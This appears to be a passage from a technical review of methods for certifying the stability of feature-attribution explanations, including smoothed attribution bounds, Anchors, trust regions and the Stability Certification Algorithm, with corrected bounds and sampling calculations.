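A map is a list of numbers, so it can be treated as an arrow in a space of many dimensions. Wang and Kong measure how far the arrow turns when somebody alters the image, using the cosine of the angle between the old and new arrows. The cosine is 1 if the arrows point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Making the whole map stronger or weaker doesn't change the cosine.

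Altering the image moves the centre of the ball. Points inside both the old ball and the new one contribute equally to the two averages and cancel out. Only points inside exactly one of the balls can make a difference. Let V be the volume of that region divided by the volume of one ball, and let M be a length that no raw map exceeds. Then h can shift by at most M·V. From this Wang and Kong derive the bound

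cosine ≥ ‖h‖ / √(‖h‖² + (M·V)²),

where ‖h‖ is the length of the averaged map.

The last step wrongly assumes that the worst shift is at right angles to h. In fact, h turns further when the shift also points partly backwards. The correct minimum is √(1 − (M·V/‖h‖)²), which holds only while M·V is smaller than ‖h‖, because a longer shift could reverse h completely.

| Published bound | Largest shift, as a fraction of ‖h‖ | Correct bound |
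|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.33 | 0.94 |
| 0.90 | 0.48 | 0.87 |
| 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| 0.75 | 0.88 | 0.47 |
| 0.70 | 1.02 | none |

The error matters little for bounds near 1, but the bounds that Wang and Kong calculated for fixed attack sizes are much lower, ranging from 0.30 to 0.64 on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and from 0.17 to 0.30 on ImageNet. None of these values is a guarantee. The researchers report that none of 200,000 attacked MNIST images per setting broke the bound, but this doesn't prove that no attack could.

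The theorem's bound also weakens in high dimensions. Two balls of radius 3.5 whose centres are 0.5 apart share 89% of their volume in three dimensions, about 5% in the 784 dimensions of an MNIST image, and practically nothing in the 150,528 dimensions of an ImageNet image. V is then close to 2, so the theorem only limits the shift to about 2M, and two maps no longer than M can't differ by more than 2M anyway.

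An averaged map is also never longer than M, so the corrected bound exists only if the balls share more than half their volume. For an alteration of length 0.5 on ImageNet, this requires a radius of about 144, which means noise of roughly 95 brightness levels in a typical colour value. Wang and Kong tabulate bounds for radii up to 3.5, where the noise is about two levels.

The theorem also requires a value for M. Wang and Kong apply the theorem to gradient-based maps and point out that gradients are bounded if the network's output cannot change arbitrarily fast. They prefer integrated gradients, whose scores add up to a known total, but this total does not limit the length of the map because large positive and negative scores can cancel. The method needs access to gradients and a reliable bound on them. Wang and Kong used 100,000 noise samples to estimate each averaged map for the certificate.

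The protection can also be measured directly, without relying on the theorem. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, an attack on an ordinary network's integrated gradients left 47% of the most important features in place, and averaging over a ball of radius 0.5 raised this to 53%. For three networks trained to resist attacks, averaging lowered the figure from 71% to 67% and from 68% to 65% in two cases, and raised it from 84% to 85% in the third. Training thus had a larger effect than smoothing, though it means changing the classifier. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* (2026) also improves attributions through training, by steering the network towards weights where small changes have little effect on its performance.

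Averaging maps over noise was an established technique by then. SmoothGrad averages gradients over Gaussian noise, and *Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution* (2020) introduced a version with uniform noise and found that neither was best on every measure. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) derived a limit on how fast a SmoothGrad map can change, which tightens as the noise grows. *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame* (2019) avoids sampling by rounding off the sharp corners in the network's internal functions, but only when computing the explanation. This method resisted manipulation as well as SmoothGrad did and needed only one forward and one backward pass, while SmoothGrad typically takes 10 to 50 samples. The paper did not certify the resulting maps.

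### Whether the averaged map still describes the classifier

These methods give a guarantee about an averaged map, while the deployed classifier classifies only the clean image. A pixel certified as important ranks high across most noisy versions of the image but may not rank high in the raw map of the clean image.

*On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations* (Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues, 2025) reports that common image networks can react sharply to small changes and sometimes rely on individual pixels. Raw gradient maps of such networks look noisy, and some popular methods produce cleaner maps by explaining a smoother substitute for the network. The paper calls the resulting distortion an "explanation gap" and measures it for several methods. If a network depends on a few scattered pixels, a smooth map hides that dependence, which the user might want to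 know about.

Tests of robustness have a similar problem. *Rethinking Robustness* (Kiourti, Singh and colleagues, 2025) argues that they largely ignore how much the network's outputs differ between the original and the altered image. When the outputs have changed, a changed map may accurately reflect a change in the network's computation. In that case the network itself is unstable, and an unchanged map would hide this.

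The two certification papers offer only indirect evidence on faithfulness. Wang and Kong measured localisation on 5,000 ImageNet images and obtained 0.402 for raw integrated gradients, 0.409 after uniform smoothing and 0.411 after Gaussian smoothing, so averaging did not worsen localisation. But their illustrations use a ball of radius 0.35, and noise of that size changes a typical colour value in an ImageNet image by about a quarter of one brightness level. If the localisation test used the same ball, the raw and smoothed maps it compared were nearly identical.

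Anani and colleagues compared raw and certified localisation scores on ResNet-18. At the input level, the certified scores were higher for the methods that trace the output back and for those that combine feature maps. At the last layer, the two scores were about equal for every method except RISE, whose certified score was higher. The researchers suggest that certification removes evidence outside the correct quarter of the grid. The resulting map better shows where the object is, but it may describe the classifier less accurately, because a faithful map should show any evidence the network used from the wrong quarter.

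The researchers also ran a deletion test, which comes closer to measuring faithfulness. They set the pixels certified as important to zero, starting with the most important, and recorded how far the classifier's confidence in the correct class fell. With input-level maps, confidence fell fastest for LRP and RISE and most slowly for Grad-CAM. With last-layer maps, the first deletion changed the prediction for most methods. Confidence also fell steeply for plain gradients and guided backpropagation, although their maps localised no better than chance. The researchers suspect that deleting pixels in a grid pattern disrupts the network whether or not those pixels matter.

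The deletion test compares certified maps only with one another. Measuring how much certification reduces faithfulness would require deleting the same number of pixels according to the raw maps and comparing the results. The numbers must match because a method with more certified pixels removes more of the image at each step.

The most direct evidence is an MNIST experiment in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019). It measures infidelity, the error made when an explanation is used to predict how the output responds to changes in the input. As the smoothing radius of SmoothGrad rose from 0.1 to 2.0, infidelity first fell and then gradually increased, while the map became steadily less sensitive to the input. Moderate smoothing therefore improved both properties, but further smoothing lowered sensitivity while raising infidelity.

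The worry about faithfulness is therefore justified for heavy smoothing, but not necessarily for light smoothing. A larger certified radius requires more noise, more agreement among the votes, or both, so the worry applies most to users who want a large radius. How much smoothing is too much for a modern ImageNet network is an open question. *Transparent Trade-offs between Properties of Explanations* (2024) argues that the right balance between faithfulness and robustness depends on the task.

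### From pixels to parts of the network

Largely the same group has since applied the voting scheme to circuits, which explain a network's internal workings (Anani, Lorenz et al., 2026, *Certified Circuits*). A circuit is a small part of a network that researchers identify as responsible for a particular behaviour, such as recognising crocodiles. A discovery algorithm finds the circuit from a set of examples, and replacing a few of them can produce a quite different circuit.

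Here the procedure adds noise to the set of examples by deleting each one with probability 0.6. It runs the discovery algorithm on the rest and repeats both steps 1,000 times. It then labels each component of the network, such as a neuron or a connection, as in, out or abstain. In the image experiments, a label of in or out required more than 95% agreement. The certificate covers one edit to the example set (an addition, removal or replacement) with 99.9% confidence. With larger example sets, it covered up to 59 edits. Because the procedure can reuse computations across runs, it took only about 2.4 times as long as a single run of the discovery algorithm.

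The certified circuits were smaller than ordinary ones. For GPT-2 Small, an early language model, they needed 38% to 75% fewer connections to reach the same perfect accuracy on three tasks. For ResNet-101 on ImageNet, the best certified circuits kept 34% of the components and classified 95% of the images correctly, compared with 70% and 83% for the best ordinary circuits.

Those accuracy figures come from testing each circuit only on images of its own class, so a crocodile circuit that labelled every image "crocodile" would score 100%. The complete network classified 78% of the same ImageNet images correctly, fewer than either kind of circuit. On ImageNet-A, a set of photographs chosen because networks misclassify them, the complete network classified 7% correctly and the certified circuits 94%. Anani and colleagues interpret this as evidence that certification isolates the concept and removes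 spurious cues. It may do so, but a circuit that succeeds on images where the network fails does not faithfully describe how the network handles those images.

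## Anchors and trust regions: earlier guarantees from queries alone

Smoothing replaces the user's original classifier or attribution map. Anchors and trust regions, two methods that predate the Stability Certification Algorithm (SCA), avoid this by querying the deployed classifier on altered inputs and drawing a statistical conclusion from its outputs. An anchor is a short rule that is nearly always enough to determine the prediction, and a trust region is a range of inputs over which an existing explanation remains accurate.

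### Rules that fix a prediction

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, explain a prediction with a rule that lists some features of the input, for example "the words 'not' and 'bad' are present". To measure the rule's precision, they keep the listed features, change the others at random and count how often the classifier still returns the original class:

prec(A) = Pr[f(z) = f(x)], with z drawn from the altered copies of x that satisfy rule A.

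A rule qualifies as an anchor if its precision reaches a threshold t with confidence 1 − δ. Ribeiro and colleagues set t at 0.95 and δ at 0.05. With these values, up to 5% of the altered copies may get a different class, and there is a 5% chance that sampling error lets through a rule whose true precision is below 95%.

A rule that lists every feature always qualifies, since it leaves nothing to change. The anchors method therefore searches for the qualifying rule with the largest coverage, the probability that an input drawn from the perturbation distribution satisfies the rule. Hard stability has no similar safeguard against explanations that select every feature.

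Given the sentence "This movie is not bad", a toy classifier returns "positive" only if both "not" and "bad" are visible. Each word outside the rule stays visible with probability 1/2.

| Words in the rule | Possible copies | Copies classified as positive | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 32 | 8 | 25% |
| "movie" | 16 | 4 | 25% |
| "not" | 16 | 8 | 50% |
| "bad" | 16 | 8 | 50% |
| "not", "movie" | 8 | 4 | 50% |
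| "not", "bad" | 8 | 8 | 100% |

The search starts from the empty rule and adds one word per round. In the first round "not" and "bad" score highest, and in the second their combination passes the threshold. Ribeiro and colleagues keep the ten best rules from each round, because a search that kept only the best one could never undo a bad choice.

Longer inputs have too many possible copies to enumerate, so the precisions have to be estimated from samples. The researchers treat this as a bandit problem, in which a gambler tries to find the best of several slot machines in as few plays as possible. Each candidate rule is a machine and each classifier call is a play. An existing algorithm, KL-LUCB, keeps a range of plausible precisions for every rule. At each step it draws one sample for the rule with the highest observed precision and one for whichever other rule has the highest upper bound,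 so clearly inferior rules use few calls. It stops when that upper bound is no more than 0.1 above the lower bound of the rule with the highest observed precision.

If the leader's range still includes the threshold, sampling continues until the whole range lies on one side. This takes at least 59 samples even if they all agree, because a rule with a precision of exactly 95% would produce 58 agreeing samples in a row slightly more than 5% of the time. If only 96% agree, a bound of the type used in KL-LUCB needs more than 2,600. The number of samples therefore depends on how close the rule's precision is to the threshold, which nobody knows in advance. Ribeiro and colleagues report that their explanations took from a few seconds to a few minutes.

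### Precision as a stability rate

Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2022), in *A Sea of Words*, examine the official Anchors code for text. By default, the code replaces words outside the rule with a placeholder for an unknown word, and they prove that this amounts to tossing a fair coin for each of these words to decide whether to replace it. The 2018 paper instead describes replacing words with similar ones of the same part of speech.

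Coin tosses make every subset of the remaining words equally likely. The stability rate τᵣ also uses a uniform distribution, over all additions of up to r features, so the two distributions are identical when r equals the number of features outside the explanation. If the placeholder counts as a blank and the explanation is consistent, precision equals the stability rate at the largest possible radius. If the explanation is not consistent, the two measure agreement with different classes, because precision uses the class of the full input and the stability rate uses the class of the explanation alone. With only two classes, they would then add up to 1.

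At smaller radii, precision and the stability rate measure different things. With 49 of 196 patches in the explanation, tossing a coin for each of the other 147 uncovers between 55 and 92 of them in more than 99% of samples. The probability of uncovering three or fewer is about 3 in 10³⁹. An anchor search using this sampling would practically never test an addition as small as the one that changed the prediction from sea turtle to coral reef, whereas τ₃ covers only additions of that size. So a mask can have high precision and a low stability rate at radius 3.

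### How the choice of perturbation changes the rule

Precision is defined over a perturbation distribution, so changing the distribution can change which rule is correct. For example, in Seldon's software tutorial *Anchor explanations for movie sentiment*, a simple classifier gives a negative label to the sentence "a visually flashy but narratively opaque and emotionally vapid exercise in style and mystification". The tutorial explains this prediction under five settings, all with a threshold of 0.95.

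| Replacement for words outside the rule | Words in the rule | Estimated precision |
|---|---|---|
| Placeholder | flashy | 0.99 |
| Similar words | exercise, vapid | 0.99 |
| The 20 most similar words, favouring the closest | exercise, flashy | 1.00 |
| Words from a language model, chosen all at once | exercise, flashy, opaque | 0.95 |
| Words from a language model, chosen one at a time | flashy, exercise, vapid | 0.96 |

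Some of the variation may come from randomness in the search, but there is also a systematic difference, because a replacement word can add evidence for the other class and a placeholder can only remove evidence. With the language model, the counterexamples include sentences with "deeply enjoyable" or "highly imaginative", and the rule needed three words to outweigh such additions. Even the rule with a precision of 1.00 has a counterexample, so the figure must be rounded.

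Coin tosses can also hide a word that the classifier depends on. Suppose a review is positive only if it contains both "great" and "food", and that "great" occurs once and "food" five times. The tosses remove all five copies of "food" in only one sample out of 32, so the rule "great" has a precision of 97% and qualifies without "food". Lopardo and colleagues prove that an idealised version of the method, which searches every possible rule, can omit frequent words in this way.

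For images, Ribeiro and colleagues keep the selected regions and paste another picture over the rest. A network still recognised a beagle when the resulting image showed the dog underwater or with a human body. The researchers concede that this distribution of images is quite unrealistic and that explanations based on it cannot be compared across images. *Anchors*, the Alibi software library's documentation for the method, gives the option of filling the hidden regions with their average colour instead.

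A rare failure barely affects an anchor's guarantee, because it lowers the precision only by its own probability. Failures that the distribution never generates don't lower it at all, even if they are common in practice. Ribeiro and colleagues therefore also tested their rules on real data, using three tables of personal and financial records and three types of classifier. Average precision ranged from 93.4% to 99.7% across the nine combinations and fell below the 95% threshold in two. The conditions were favourable, because for tables the method draws replacement values from real records. LIME's weights, when applied to every new record, however distant, predicted the classifier's output correctly only 66% to 81% of the time.

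The rules achieve this reliability by being narrow. For a neural network predicting whether released prisoners would be rearrested, the average rule applied to 1.1% of the test records. A prediction close to the decision boundary may need a very long rule, and in one example about income the rule listed nine of the twelve features. If the coarse grouping of numerical values leaves no rule that meets the threshold, Alibi may return one that misses it, so users need to check the reported precision.

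In a study with 26 students, most could use the rules correctly. After seeing one anchor, they predicted the classifier's output on new inputs with 93% to 100% accuracy, depending on the task, compared with 58% to 98% after one LIME explanation. They could also answer "I don't know", and did so more often with anchors than with LIME explanations.

### The largest box in which an explanation holds

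Dhurandhar and colleagues look for the largest box around an input in which an existing explanation keeps up its fidelity, which they measure at each point as

fidelity = 1 − |classifier's score − score predicted from the explanation|.

They usually require a fidelity of at least θ = 0.75, so the prediction may be off by up to 0.25. The box's half-width w is the most any feature can differ from the original input, and every point in the box must meet the requirement.

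The search tries one box after another.

1. Sample up to Q points in the current box and compute the fidelity at each.
2. If every point passes, accept the box and try a larger one. The new box is twice as wide or, if an earlier failure has set an upper limit, halfway between the accepted width and that limit.
3. If a point fails, use its coordinates to set a new upper limit, and try the width halfway between the last accepted box and the limit.
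4. Stop after a fixed number of boxes, and report the largest one accepted.

Once a box has passed, later samples come only from outside it. The experiments allowed ten boxes and between 10 and 10,000 queries per box, so a search could take up to 100,000 classifier calls. It often takes fewer, because one failing point is enough to reject a box.

Dhurandhar and colleagues propose three strategies for choosing the points. The uniform strategy samples all Q points uniformly at random. The incremental strategy works in rounds, using more centres and fewer points around each as it goes. With Q = 1,000, there are nine rounds of about 100 queries. The first round samples 50 points close to each of two random centres, and the second samples 25 points close to each of four centres. The adaptive strategy also starts from random centres, but it repeatedly drops the half around which fidelity was highest,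 which concentrates its queries where a failure seems most likely.

### What a sample without failures proves

A box is supposed to contain no failing points, but sampling can only show that a large set of them is unlikely. If failing points fill a share v of the volume being tested, Q uniform samples miss all of them with probability (1 − v)^Q.

| Failing share of the volume | Missed by 100 samples | Missed by 1,000 samples | Missed by 10,000 samples |
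|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37% | 0.004% | practically never |
| 0.1% | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 0.01% | 99% | 90% | 37% |

For a single region, 1,000 passing samples show with 95% confidence that the explanation holds on all but 0.3% of the volume. Much like a stability rate, this guarantee covers most changes, but the definition of a trust region requires every point to pass.

Cohen and colleagues can cover every alteration from a sample because their certificate applies to the smoothed classifier, which takes a majority vote over noisy copies, so a rare error doesn't change the result. A trust region applies to the original classifier, so one undetected failing point makes the claim false. Dhurandhar and colleagues note that ordinary robustness certification is the special case in which the explanation is a constant, and that they knew of no earlier work that certified the original model from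 queries alone.

Their theorem bounds the probability that the lowest fidelity in the sample is within a tolerance ε of the true minimum m. For uniform sampling in one region, it is at least

1 − exp(−Q · F(m + ε)),

where F(m + ε) is the share of points whose fidelity is at most m + ε. If the bound is 0.99, a box whose true minimum is at least ε below θ has at most a 1% chance of passing. But neither F nor m is known. The researchers estimate F by fitting a smooth curve to the fidelities they sampled, and replace m with either the lowest fidelity observed or θ. The first choice makes the bound optimistic. The second makes it cautious only if the box contains no failures, which is what the bound is supposed to establish. A small pocket of failures that every sample missed would leave no trace in the fitted curve.

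They also derive a bound from extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima and minima. It does not require F, but it holds only in the limit of many queries and assumes a particular pattern of fidelities near the minimum. For uniform sampling on a test problem with 10,000 features and 10,000 queries, the first method gave a probability of 1.000 and the second gave 0.07. A lower bound of 0.07 is not evidence of failure, but the gap shows how much the stated confidence depends on the assumptions.

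Knowing more about the classifier can provide a firmer starting point. If its score changes by at most l per unit of distance and the explanation is exact at the original input, fidelity stays above θ up to a distance of (1 − θ) / (l + length of the weight vector). With θ = 0.75, l = 4 and weights of length 1, this distance is 0.05. This guarantee requires no sampling, but queries alone cannot establish l.

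### Widths and timings in the experiments

Dhurandhar and colleagues first used a test problem with a known answer. Near the original input, the function to be explained is the sum of d features, while the explanation gives each feature a weight of 0.75 instead of 1. The error is a quarter of the sum, so fidelity falls below 0.75 when the sum is above 1 or below −1. The largest sum in a box of half-width w is d × w, at the corner where every feature is at its maximum, so the correct half-width is 1/d.

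The table shows averages over ten runs with 10,000 queries per box. For comparison, the researchers adapted an existing optimisation toolbox to search for failing points.

| Features | Correct half-width | Uniform | Incremental | Adaptive | Optimisation toolbox |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.1 (0.4 s) | 0.117 (0.6 s) | 0.1 (0.6 s) | 0.1 (15 s) |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.01 (0.6 s) | 0.01 (1.7 s) | 0.01 (0.5 s) | 0.009 (56 s) |
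| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.001 (0.6 s) | 0.001 (14 s) | 0.0009 (5 s) | 0.001 (289 s) |
| 10,000 | 0.0001 | 0.000089 (5 s) | 0.000091 (113 s) | 0.000094 (88 s) | 0.000093 (4,385 s) |

The new strategies were much faster than the toolbox and nearly as accurate, although with ten features the incremental one certified boxes that were too wide on average. At first sight, sampling appears from the table to be able to find the true boundary even with 10,000 features.

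However, the uniform strategy cannot have found this width by sampling near the boundary. Even in a box ten times too wide, random positive and negative changes largely cancel out, so less than one part in 10²⁰ of the volume fails, and ten thousand samples would miss it. The accuracy probably comes from how the search sets its upper limit after a failure in a much larger box. It uses the smallest of the failing point's coordinates that lie beyond the accepted width, although any box narrower than the largest coordinate would exclude the point. In a box of half-width 1, the smallest of 10,000 random coordinates is typically about 0.0001, which happens to be the correct answer here. The researchers report that using the mean or the largest coordinate gave widths too large in high dimensions. They take this as a reason to use the smallest, but it also suggests that the test provides little evidence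 of how well the method detects rare failures.

They then certified LIME and SHAP explanations for five examples from each of four datasets: ImageNet, CIFAR-10, medical records with 195 features and credit records with 23. The new strategies and the toolbox mostly converged to similar widths. LIME's regions were typically much wider than SHAP's. SHAP usually reproduces the classifier's score exactly at the original input but quickly loses accuracy away from it, while LIME can be less exact at the input but stay accurate over a wider range. For one credit record, LIME's fidelity was below 0.75 at the record itself, so LIME had no trust region, whereas SHAP did. A wide region therefore doesn't prove that an explanation is accurate for the input it explains.

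One practical aim was to reuse an explanation for other records. On the credit data, Dhurandhar and colleagues estimate that reuse would save 80% of the queries LIME normally needs. But they counted a record as covered if the top 60% of its features, as ranked by LIME, lay within the certified range, even if the rest did not. When they required 80%, almost no other records qualified. Most of the reuse happened outside the certified boxes, where the guarantee does not apply. Average fidelity there still exceeded 0.75, which supports reuse as a rule of thumb.

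For trust regions, unlike anchors, the sampling distribution does not change which box is correct, only which failures the search is likely to find. Uniform sampling varies every feature independently, so it adds pixel noise to a photograph. Brightening every pixel by the box's full half-width gives a photograph at one of its corners, but random sampling would almost never produce it, so an explanation that fails on brighter photographs could pass. A failure on noise can also shrink the box even if no real photograph looks like that. The researchers suggest searching in the compressed representation learned by another network, where a box would correspond to more natural variations.

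### Rankings that survive a rerun

"Stable" can also mean that an explanation does not depend on the explainer's random numbers. SHAP and LIME usually estimate their scores from samples, so two runs on the same input can rank different features at the top. Goldwasser and Hooker (2024), in *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings*, test whether the top features are the ones that unlimited sampling would put there, drawing more samples until the test succeeds or the budget runs out. Their proofs assume independent, unbiased and normally distributed scores with known variances. In repeated runs on five tabular datasets, errors in the SHAP rankings they verified stayed within the permitted rate. With a permitted rate of 5%, they could not verify even the top feature for more than a quarter of the inputs tested from a German credit dataset. A verified ranking would stay the same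 if the explainer were rerun on the same input, but it may still change with the input.

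## The Stability Certification Algorithm: a statistical guarantee for the classifier as it stands

The Stability Certification Algorithm (SCA), which Jin and colleagues presented at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2025, estimates how often a classifier's prediction stays the same when randomly chosen features are added to an explanation. The user supplies the explanation as a mask from LIME, SHAP or any other attribution method, and SCA tests it on the unmodified classifier f. Like the anchors method, SCA needs only the classifier's outputs on altered inputs, but it does not search for an explanation itself.

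To test a mask α at radius r, the algorithm proceeds as follows.

1. Run f on the masked image x ⊙ α and note the class.
2. Draw a number k between 0 and r.
3. Choose k of the unselected features at random and switch them on, which gives a larger mask α′.
4. Run f on x ⊙ α′ and record whether the class is the same as in step 1.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until there are N results. The estimate of the stability rate, written τ̂ᵣ, is the share of results that agree.

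An example on DebugML has an estimate of 0.953, which 143 agreements out of 150 would give. SCA uses only the predicted classes, so it would work on an online service that returns a label without scores, as long as the service accepts blanked images.

### Drawing the additions

The stability rate gives every permitted addition the same weight, so the sizes in step 2 cannot be equally likely. Jin and colleagues give size k the probability

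C(m, k) / |Δᵣ(α)|,

where m is the number of unselected features, C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k of them, and |Δᵣ(α)| is the number of permitted masks. These counts can get very large. With 147 unselected patches, there are about 1.2 × 10⁴³ ways to choose 73 of them, more than a 32-bit floating-point number can hold. The researchers therefore sample using the logarithms of the probabilities.

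The table shows what this weighting does at radius 3 in the 196-patch example.

| Patches added | Masks of this size | Share of draws | Expected number in 150 draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.0002% | 0.0003 |
| 1 | 147 | 0.03% | 0.04 |
| 2 | 10,731 | 2.0% | 3.0 |
| 3 | 518,665 | 97.9% | 146.9 |

In 24 runs out of 25, none of the 150 draws adds exactly one patch, so the sampling can miss a serious weakness. Suppose that 40 of the 147 patches each change the prediction when added alone, but adding any other patch as well restores the original class. Only 40 of the 529,544 masks then fail, so τ₃ is 99.99%, even though more than a quarter of the single-patch additions change the class.

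The researchers' cautious variant, which gives a separate rate for each exact size, would reveal the problem, because the rate for additions of exactly one patch would be 73%. This variant requires a separate set of samples for each size, but testing all 147 single patches is simpler than sampling them.

### How many samples are enough

The sample size comes from Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability theory. If somebody averages N independent results that all lie between 0 and 1, the probability that the average is more than ε away from its true value is at most 2·exp(−2Nε²). Setting this equal to the permitted failure probability δ and solving for N gives the condition in Jin and colleagues' theorem on soft stability:

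N ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

With that many samples, τ̂ᵣ lies within ε of τᵣ with probability at least 1 − δ. Jin and colleagues used ε = δ = 0.1 in their experiments, which requires 150 samples.

| Error tolerance ε | δ = 0.1 | δ = 0.01 | δ = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 150 | 265 | 381 |
| 0.05 | 600 | 1,060 | 1,521 |
| 0.01 | 14,979 | 26,492 | 38,005 |

Greater confidence requires far fewer extra samples than greater precision. At ε = 0.1, each tenfold reduction in δ adds about 115 samples, while a tenfold reduction in ε multiplies the number of samples by 100.

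The formula contains neither the number of features nor the radius. Each sample is a yes or a no, and the only unknown is the overall proportion of yeses. An opinion poll works the same way, since a thousand randomly chosen respondents give about the same precision for a city as for a country. So 150 samples are enough for both the 529,544 masks at radius 3 and the 10¹⁵ masks at radius 10.

This independence is no advantage at very small radii. There are 148 masks at radius 1, so running f on all of them takes fewer calls than SCA with N = 150 and gives the exact rate. At radius 2, checking all 10,879 masks still takes fewer calls than the 26,492 samples that SCA needs for ε = δ = 0.01.

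Hoeffding's inequality is also conservative. With 150 samples, the theorem allows a 10% probability of an error above 0.1, but the actual probability is below 2% even in the worst case, a true rate near one half. Tighter bounds exist. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, the work behind the Gaussian certificates, used the Clopper–Pearson method, which uses the binomial distribution directly to find the true rates compatible with the observed count. *MACER* (2020), a method for training smoothed classifiers to have large certified radii, found Clopper–Pearson tighter than the empirical Bernstein bound, which is in turn tighter than Hoeffding's.

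For 143 agreements out of 150, at 90% confidence, Hoeffding's inequality places the true rate between 0.853 and 1, while the Clopper–Pearson interval runs from 0.914 to 0.978. Using the Clopper–Pearson interval in SCA could therefore give a much more informative certificate from the same classifier calls. The improvement is smaller for rates near one half, where the interval extends about 0.07 on each side, compared with 0.1 for Hoeffding's inequality.

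### Several explanations at once

The theorem covers one explanation at one radius, but most uses involve more than one estimate. For example, the two masks on DebugML have stability rates of 0.37 for LIME and 0.76 for SHAP. With a tolerance of 0.1, the ranges are 0.27 to 0.47 and 0.66 to 0.86, so the difference is too large to be sampling error. But each range has a 10% chance of being wrong, so the chance that at least one is wrong could be as high as 20%.

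Four of the five researchers who developed SCA also worked on a paper that gives the correction, by You, Xue and colleagues (2025), *Probabilistic Soundness Guarantees in LLM Reasoning Chains*. If m estimates must all be within ε of their true values with probability 1 − δ, each one needs

N ≥ ln(2m/δ) / (2ε²)

samples. For two masks at ε = δ = 0.1 this is 185 samples each, and for 2,000 images it is 530. Because m appears inside a logarithm, the correction is affordable even for a large collection. *EnsembleSHAP* (2026), which certifies attribution scores for classifiers that vote over random groups of features, uses the same idea with Clopper–Pearson bounds and divides the failure probability by the number of features.

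The correction is also necessary when somebody tests several masks and reports only the best one. *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?* (2026), in its work on certifying language models, states that Hoeffding's inequality applies directly to a model fixed before the sample is drawn. For SCA, the user must fix the mask as well as the classifier. If a user tests 20 candidate masks with 150 samples each and picks the one with the highest estimate, that estimate tends to be too high, partly because it probably came from a lucky sample. With 300 samples per mask, the guarantee holds for all 20 estimates at once at ε = δ = 0.1, so it covers whichever mask the user picks.

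### When every sample agrees

Jin and colleagues have a second theorem for the case in which all N samples agree. If the true stability rate were below 1 − ε, each sample would agree with a probability of less than 1 − ε, and all N would agree with a probability of less than (1 − ε)ᴺ. This is at most δ if

N ≥ ln(δ) / ln(1 − ε).

If N samples in a row agree, the stability rate is at least 1 − ε with confidence 1 − δ. The calculation is the same as for a trust region in which no sampled point fails.

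This theorem needs far fewer samples than the theorem on soft stability. For ε = δ = 0.1 it needs 22 instead of 150, and for ε = δ = 0.01 it needs 459 instead of 26,492. Jin and colleagues used 150 samples for both theorems. At δ = 0.1, 150 agreements certify a stability rate of at least 98.5%, with ε at about 1.5%.

Jin and colleagues call the result a certificate of hard stability, but it is weaker than their definition of hard stability because it allows a fraction ε of the permitted additions to change the prediction. 1.5% of the masks is about 8,000 at radius 3 and more than 15 trillion at radius 10. The discrepancy arises in the proof, which takes "not hard stable" to mean a stability rate below 1 − ε, although any rate below 1 is enough under their definition.

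To rule out even one failing mask, the algorithm would need a very small ε. At radius 3 and δ = 0.1, this would take 1.2 million samples, more than twice the number of masks. Because random draws often repeat masks, checking every mask once takes less computation at this level of certainty, and the result is conclusive.

The algorithm can, however, disprove hard stability. One disagreement is enough, and no confidence level applies to it, because the user can confirm it by rerunning f on that mask.

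A δ of 0.1 means that an explanation with a true rate below 98.5% has at most about a 10% chance of getting a certificate. It doesn't mean that 90% of the certificates issued are true. Suppose that 2,000 explanations all have a true rate of 98%. About 97 of them would still produce 150 agreements in a row, and all 97 certificates would be false, even though the error rate per explanation is below 5%, within the theorem's 10% limit. If most of the 2,000 explanations were hard stable, nearly all certificates would be true.

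### One patch that always changes the prediction

Even 150 agreements can miss a patch that changes the prediction. Suppose one of the 147 unselected patches changes the prediction whenever it is added to the explanation, with or without other patches, and no other addition does. Then the explanation isn't hard stable at any radius above zero.

| Radius r | Share of masks that include the patch | True stability rate | Chance that all 150 samples miss it |
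|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7% | 99.3% | 36% |
| 2 | 1.4% | 98.6% | 13% |
| 3 | 2.0% | 98.0% | 5% |
| 5 | 3.4% | 96.6% | 0.6% |
| 10 | 6.8% | 93.2% | 0.003% |

At radius 1, SCA would issue its "hard stability" certificate for this explanation more than a third of the time. The second theorem is still correct, because the true rate of 99.3% is above 98.5%. But a reader who took the certificate to mean that no single patch can change the class would be wrong. An exhaustive check would have been certain to find the patch that does, with two fewer samples.

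Detection becomes easier as the radius grows, because the patch belongs to a larger share of the masks. At radius 10, about ten of the 150 samples would fail, all of them including the same patch. SCA reports only the rate, but a user who keeps the list of failing masks could find the cause by looking for a patch they have in common.

Changes that depend on a combination of patches are much harder to detect. If the class changes only when two particular patches both join the explanation, 150 samples miss the pair 98.6% of the time at radius 2, 96% at radius 3 and 54% at radius 10. The sea turtle explanation from LIME may be an even harder case. Jin and colleagues report that it is hard stable up to radius 2, so the change to "coral reef" requires three patches together. If these three were the only such combination, 150 samples at radius 3 would miss it 99.97% of the time.

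One failing mask in half a million is irrelevant when comparing LIME with SHAP, and a rate that it barely changes is more useful than a yes-or-no test that fails because of it. But if an opponent is expected to choose the patches, a single failing mask is enough to defeat the guarantee.

### Why queries alone cannot exclude the worst case

More efficient sampling would not turn SCA into a test of hard stability. Suppose a method queries f on every mask in Δᵣ(α) except one, and f returns the same class each time. A second classifier could be identical to f except on the omitted mask, where it returns a different class. The method gets the same outputs from both classifiers, so if it certifies f as hard stable, it also certifies the second classifier, which is not hard stable. A method that relies only on queries and never issues a false certificate must therefore check every mask before it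 certifies any classifier.

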